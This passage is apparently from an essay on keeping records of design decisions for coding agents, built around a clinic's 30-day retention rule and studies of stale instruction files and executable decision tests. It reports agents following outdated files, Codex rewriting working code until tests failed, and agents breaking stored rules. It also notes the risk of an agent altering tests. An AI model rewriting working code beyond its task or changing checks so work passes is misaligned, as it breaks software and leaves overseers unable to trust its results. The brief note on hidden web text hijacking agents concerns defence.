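- **Constraint:** Insurer may dispute a charge for 30 days
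- **Rejected:** Erase at once | no record to answer a dispute
- **Rejected:** Keep for ever | holds patients' data longer than necessary
- **Directive:** Check the insurer's contract before changing this period
- **Not-tested:** A dispute still open on day 30

In Lore, the first line of the message states the intent without a label, and the other lines are optional. Before an agent edits a file, it runs a command that collects the lines from every earlier change to that file. After the edit, the agent writes the lines for its own change, since it already has the conversation. A person then reviews them.

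Stetsenko reports no measurements but proposes a six-month comparison between two teams on the same project, one with Lore and one without. Among other things, it would measure how often agents repeat rejected ideas. Even this comparison would be weak evidence, because any two teams differ in many other ways. He also concedes that people may approve poor entries without reading them.

### What happens when the file is wrong?

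Programmers have long been able to ignore outdated comments, but coding agents follow outdated instructions much more readily, as Xu and Wu (2026) show in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention but all the existing code used another, as if the team had changed its practice and forgotten to update the file. Then they asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature.

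The agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent's software presents the two sources to the model, with the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output so that hidden text on a web page can't take control of an agent. The model therefore ranks an outdated line in the instruction file above the code it once described.

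Xu and Wu found that the behaviour was largely reversed by one extra sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each conflict. With it, 91% of choices followed the code and every run passed its tests. But in all 40 projects the file was the outdated source. After the clinic's agent switched to immediate erasure, the code was wrong and a note about the insurer would have been right. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might have left the mistake in place. The sentence makes sense for coding conventions, which can be checked against the code, but for a duty to an insurer the documentation should take priority.

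A lapsed contract is harder still, because the file and the code agree. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested a similar case. AI agents inherited a memory from earlier work and could open two records before making a decision. A newer record had replaced the one behind a constraint. The agents asked for the record behind the constraint in only 20% of their responses when the memory stated the constraint, but in 67% when the researchers removed it from the same memory. The agents made the decision that fitted the current record in 34 of 150 cases when they chose which records to open, and in 145 when the researchers made them open the critical record.

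A plainly stated constraint thus seems to discourage agents from checking whether it still applies. They could use the newer information once they had it. The clinic's note should therefore include an instruction to check the contract, with its location, and someone has to keep the contract where the agent can read it.

Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects with the code. They estimate that only 2.2% of statements about where a file or folder is were wrong, a slightly lower rate than in the README files that developers write for people. When code moved, developers corrected 61% of the statements that had become false, usually in the same commit. Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts matched the code less often. Existing code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.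 Some of these rules may still be good statements of intent, since they describe the design that the team wants. But an agent that finds code that breaks a rule can't tell whether the team is working towards the rule or has given up on it.

Rules can also outlast the mistakes that prompted them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied six weeks of his own work with AI agents on a collection of personal documents and scripts. He recorded 118 failures, of which the largest group, 48, were cases of outdated documentation. An AI audit found about half of the known outdated statements. He then replayed five earlier failures with a newer model. It finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old mistake didn't recur even without the rule or check he had added to prevent it.

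This was one person's system, with three runs per test. But it suggests that recorded reasons can help people decide which rules to remove, whether or not they make agents follow rules better. If an entry names the mistake it is meant to prevent, someone can remove the rule, try the task again with the current model and see whether the mistake returns. Nobody can do that for a command with no stated reason, so the file keeps growing.

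### Decisions stored as tests

A written rule also works only if the agent follows it. In *TellOnce* (2026), three models working from written rules based on a user's earlier corrections still broke between 50% and 85% of those rules on one set of tasks. Software that checked the work and intervened reduced this to between 35% and 69%. On another set of tasks, where the models already followed most of the rules, the software made little difference.

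An *executable record*, such as the tests Aporia writes for each answer, includes its own check. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) adds a step to make sure the test concerns the decision. For instance, "Keep deleted appointments for 30 days" leaves open whether the service should erase an appointment on the thirtieth day or after it. Mitsui's method would handle this as follows.

1. An AI model lists the questions that the requirement leaves open, including this one.
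2. It writes two throwaway programs that are meant to differ only in their answer, and proposes a case to try on both.
3. A computer runs both programs on that case. With an appointment that a patient deleted ten days ago, both still have the record, so the case is useless and the model tries another. With one deleted exactly 30 days ago, one program has the record and the other doesn't.
4. The manager sees the case and the two results, and chooses. The insurer can still dispute a charge on the thirtieth day, so she picks the program that has the record.
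5. The system stores the question, the case and the chosen result. It gives them to the agent as an instruction and later runs the case as a test of the finished program.

Ordinary tests often miss such questions. Mitsui had three AI models write 600 sets of tests for small programming tasks that each deliberately left one question open. In 43% of the sets, no test could tell the two answers apart. His own method produced a usable test of the intended question for 34 of the 40 tasks with one model and 36 with another. He then ran these tests on 703 programs that AI models had written independently, and the results matched the benchmark's classification for 96% to 97% of the programs. The disagreements included errors in both his tests and the benchmark.

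Models followed the stored decisions in all 210 attempts on the stored case, but they did equally well with a written rule that clearly stated which cases it covered. The advantage of the stored decisions is that they can be run as a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading. In one example, a rule required programs to reject invalid input, and another decision required a function to accept decimal numbers and preserve their type. Given twelve rules, two models rejected a decimal as invalid. Neither model identified the conflict when Mitsui asked it five times to compare the texts, but running the stored case exposed the conflict immediately.

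The clinic could easily have the same trouble. If someone added the rule "Erase a patient's data when she asks us to," an agent might reasonably treat deleting an appointment as such a request and start erasing deleted appointments immediately. The thirtieth-day test would fail before any patient used the new version, provided the agent couldn't alter the test. The test would also have caught step 6 of the storage plan.

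Mitsui's tasks were single functions, and he didn't measure how much of a person's time the choices would take or how much work it would be to maintain hundreds of them. Even a better test of the program couldn't show whether the reason for a decision still exists. When the insurer's contract ends, the service still keeps deleted appointments for 30 days and the test still passes. If a programmer then shortens the period, as the clinic would now want, the test fails and she may put the 30 days back.

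So the reason should be written beside the test. The clinic could also set the test to fail from the contract's renewal date until somebody confirms that the contract is still in force. That would catch a contract that ends on schedule, but not one that the insurer cancels early.

### The calculation with an agent as the reader

These numbers are again illustrative, and no study measured them. In the earlier example, an AI-drafted record that its reader found 90% of the time (*f* = 0.9) saved 11.9 minutes on average. If a person now spends only one minute checking it (*c* = 1) and half a minute on upkeep (*m* = 0.5), the formula for a record's value gives a net gain of 10.4 minutes.

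A record that is too often wrong isn't worth reading, even if it took no effort to write. Reading a record helps on average only if the expected saving from a correct one, *r* × *b*, exceeds the expected loss from a wrong one, (1 − *r*) × *h*, which means *r* must be greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*). With *b* = 120 and *h* = 60, the threshold is one third, as before. Below it, each additional reader adds to the expected loss.

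The threshold is higher for an agent that reads records often and follows them. Suppose it needs the record five times (*n* = 5). A correct record saves only 10 minutes each time, because the agent could have worked most things out quickly from the code. A wrong one wastes 30 minutes, because the agent acts on it and someone has to find and undo the result. The threshold is now 30 / (10 + 30), so the record must be right more than 75% of the time. The table shows the net result in minutes for one record, after subtracting the 1.5 minutes of checking and upkeep.

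| Chance that the record is right | Occasional human reader | Agent that reads often and obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 gained | 46.5 lost |
| 70% | 10.4 gained | 10.5 lost |
| 80% | 13.6 gained | 7.5 gained |
| 90% | 16.9 gained | 25.5 gained |

More reading therefore increases both the value of good records and the harm from bad ones. By Ghimire and Damian's figures, statements about where files are would comfortably pass this threshold. Reasons that an AI tool extracts from old documents might not, because nearly half of Argus's labels were wrong and one minute of checking may not be enough to find the errors.

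Frequent use also exposes some mistakes sooner. If the file names the wrong folder, the agent soon puts something in the wrong place, and its user corrects the file. An expired reason causes no such visible error, so the agent can read the line about the insurer every day for years without anyone noticing that it is out of date.

At the 10% yearly rate of expiry assumed earlier, the higher threshold cuts the time an unchecked record is worth trusting from a little over ten years to less than three. Checking the records once a year and correcting the expired ones would keep at least about 90% of them right.
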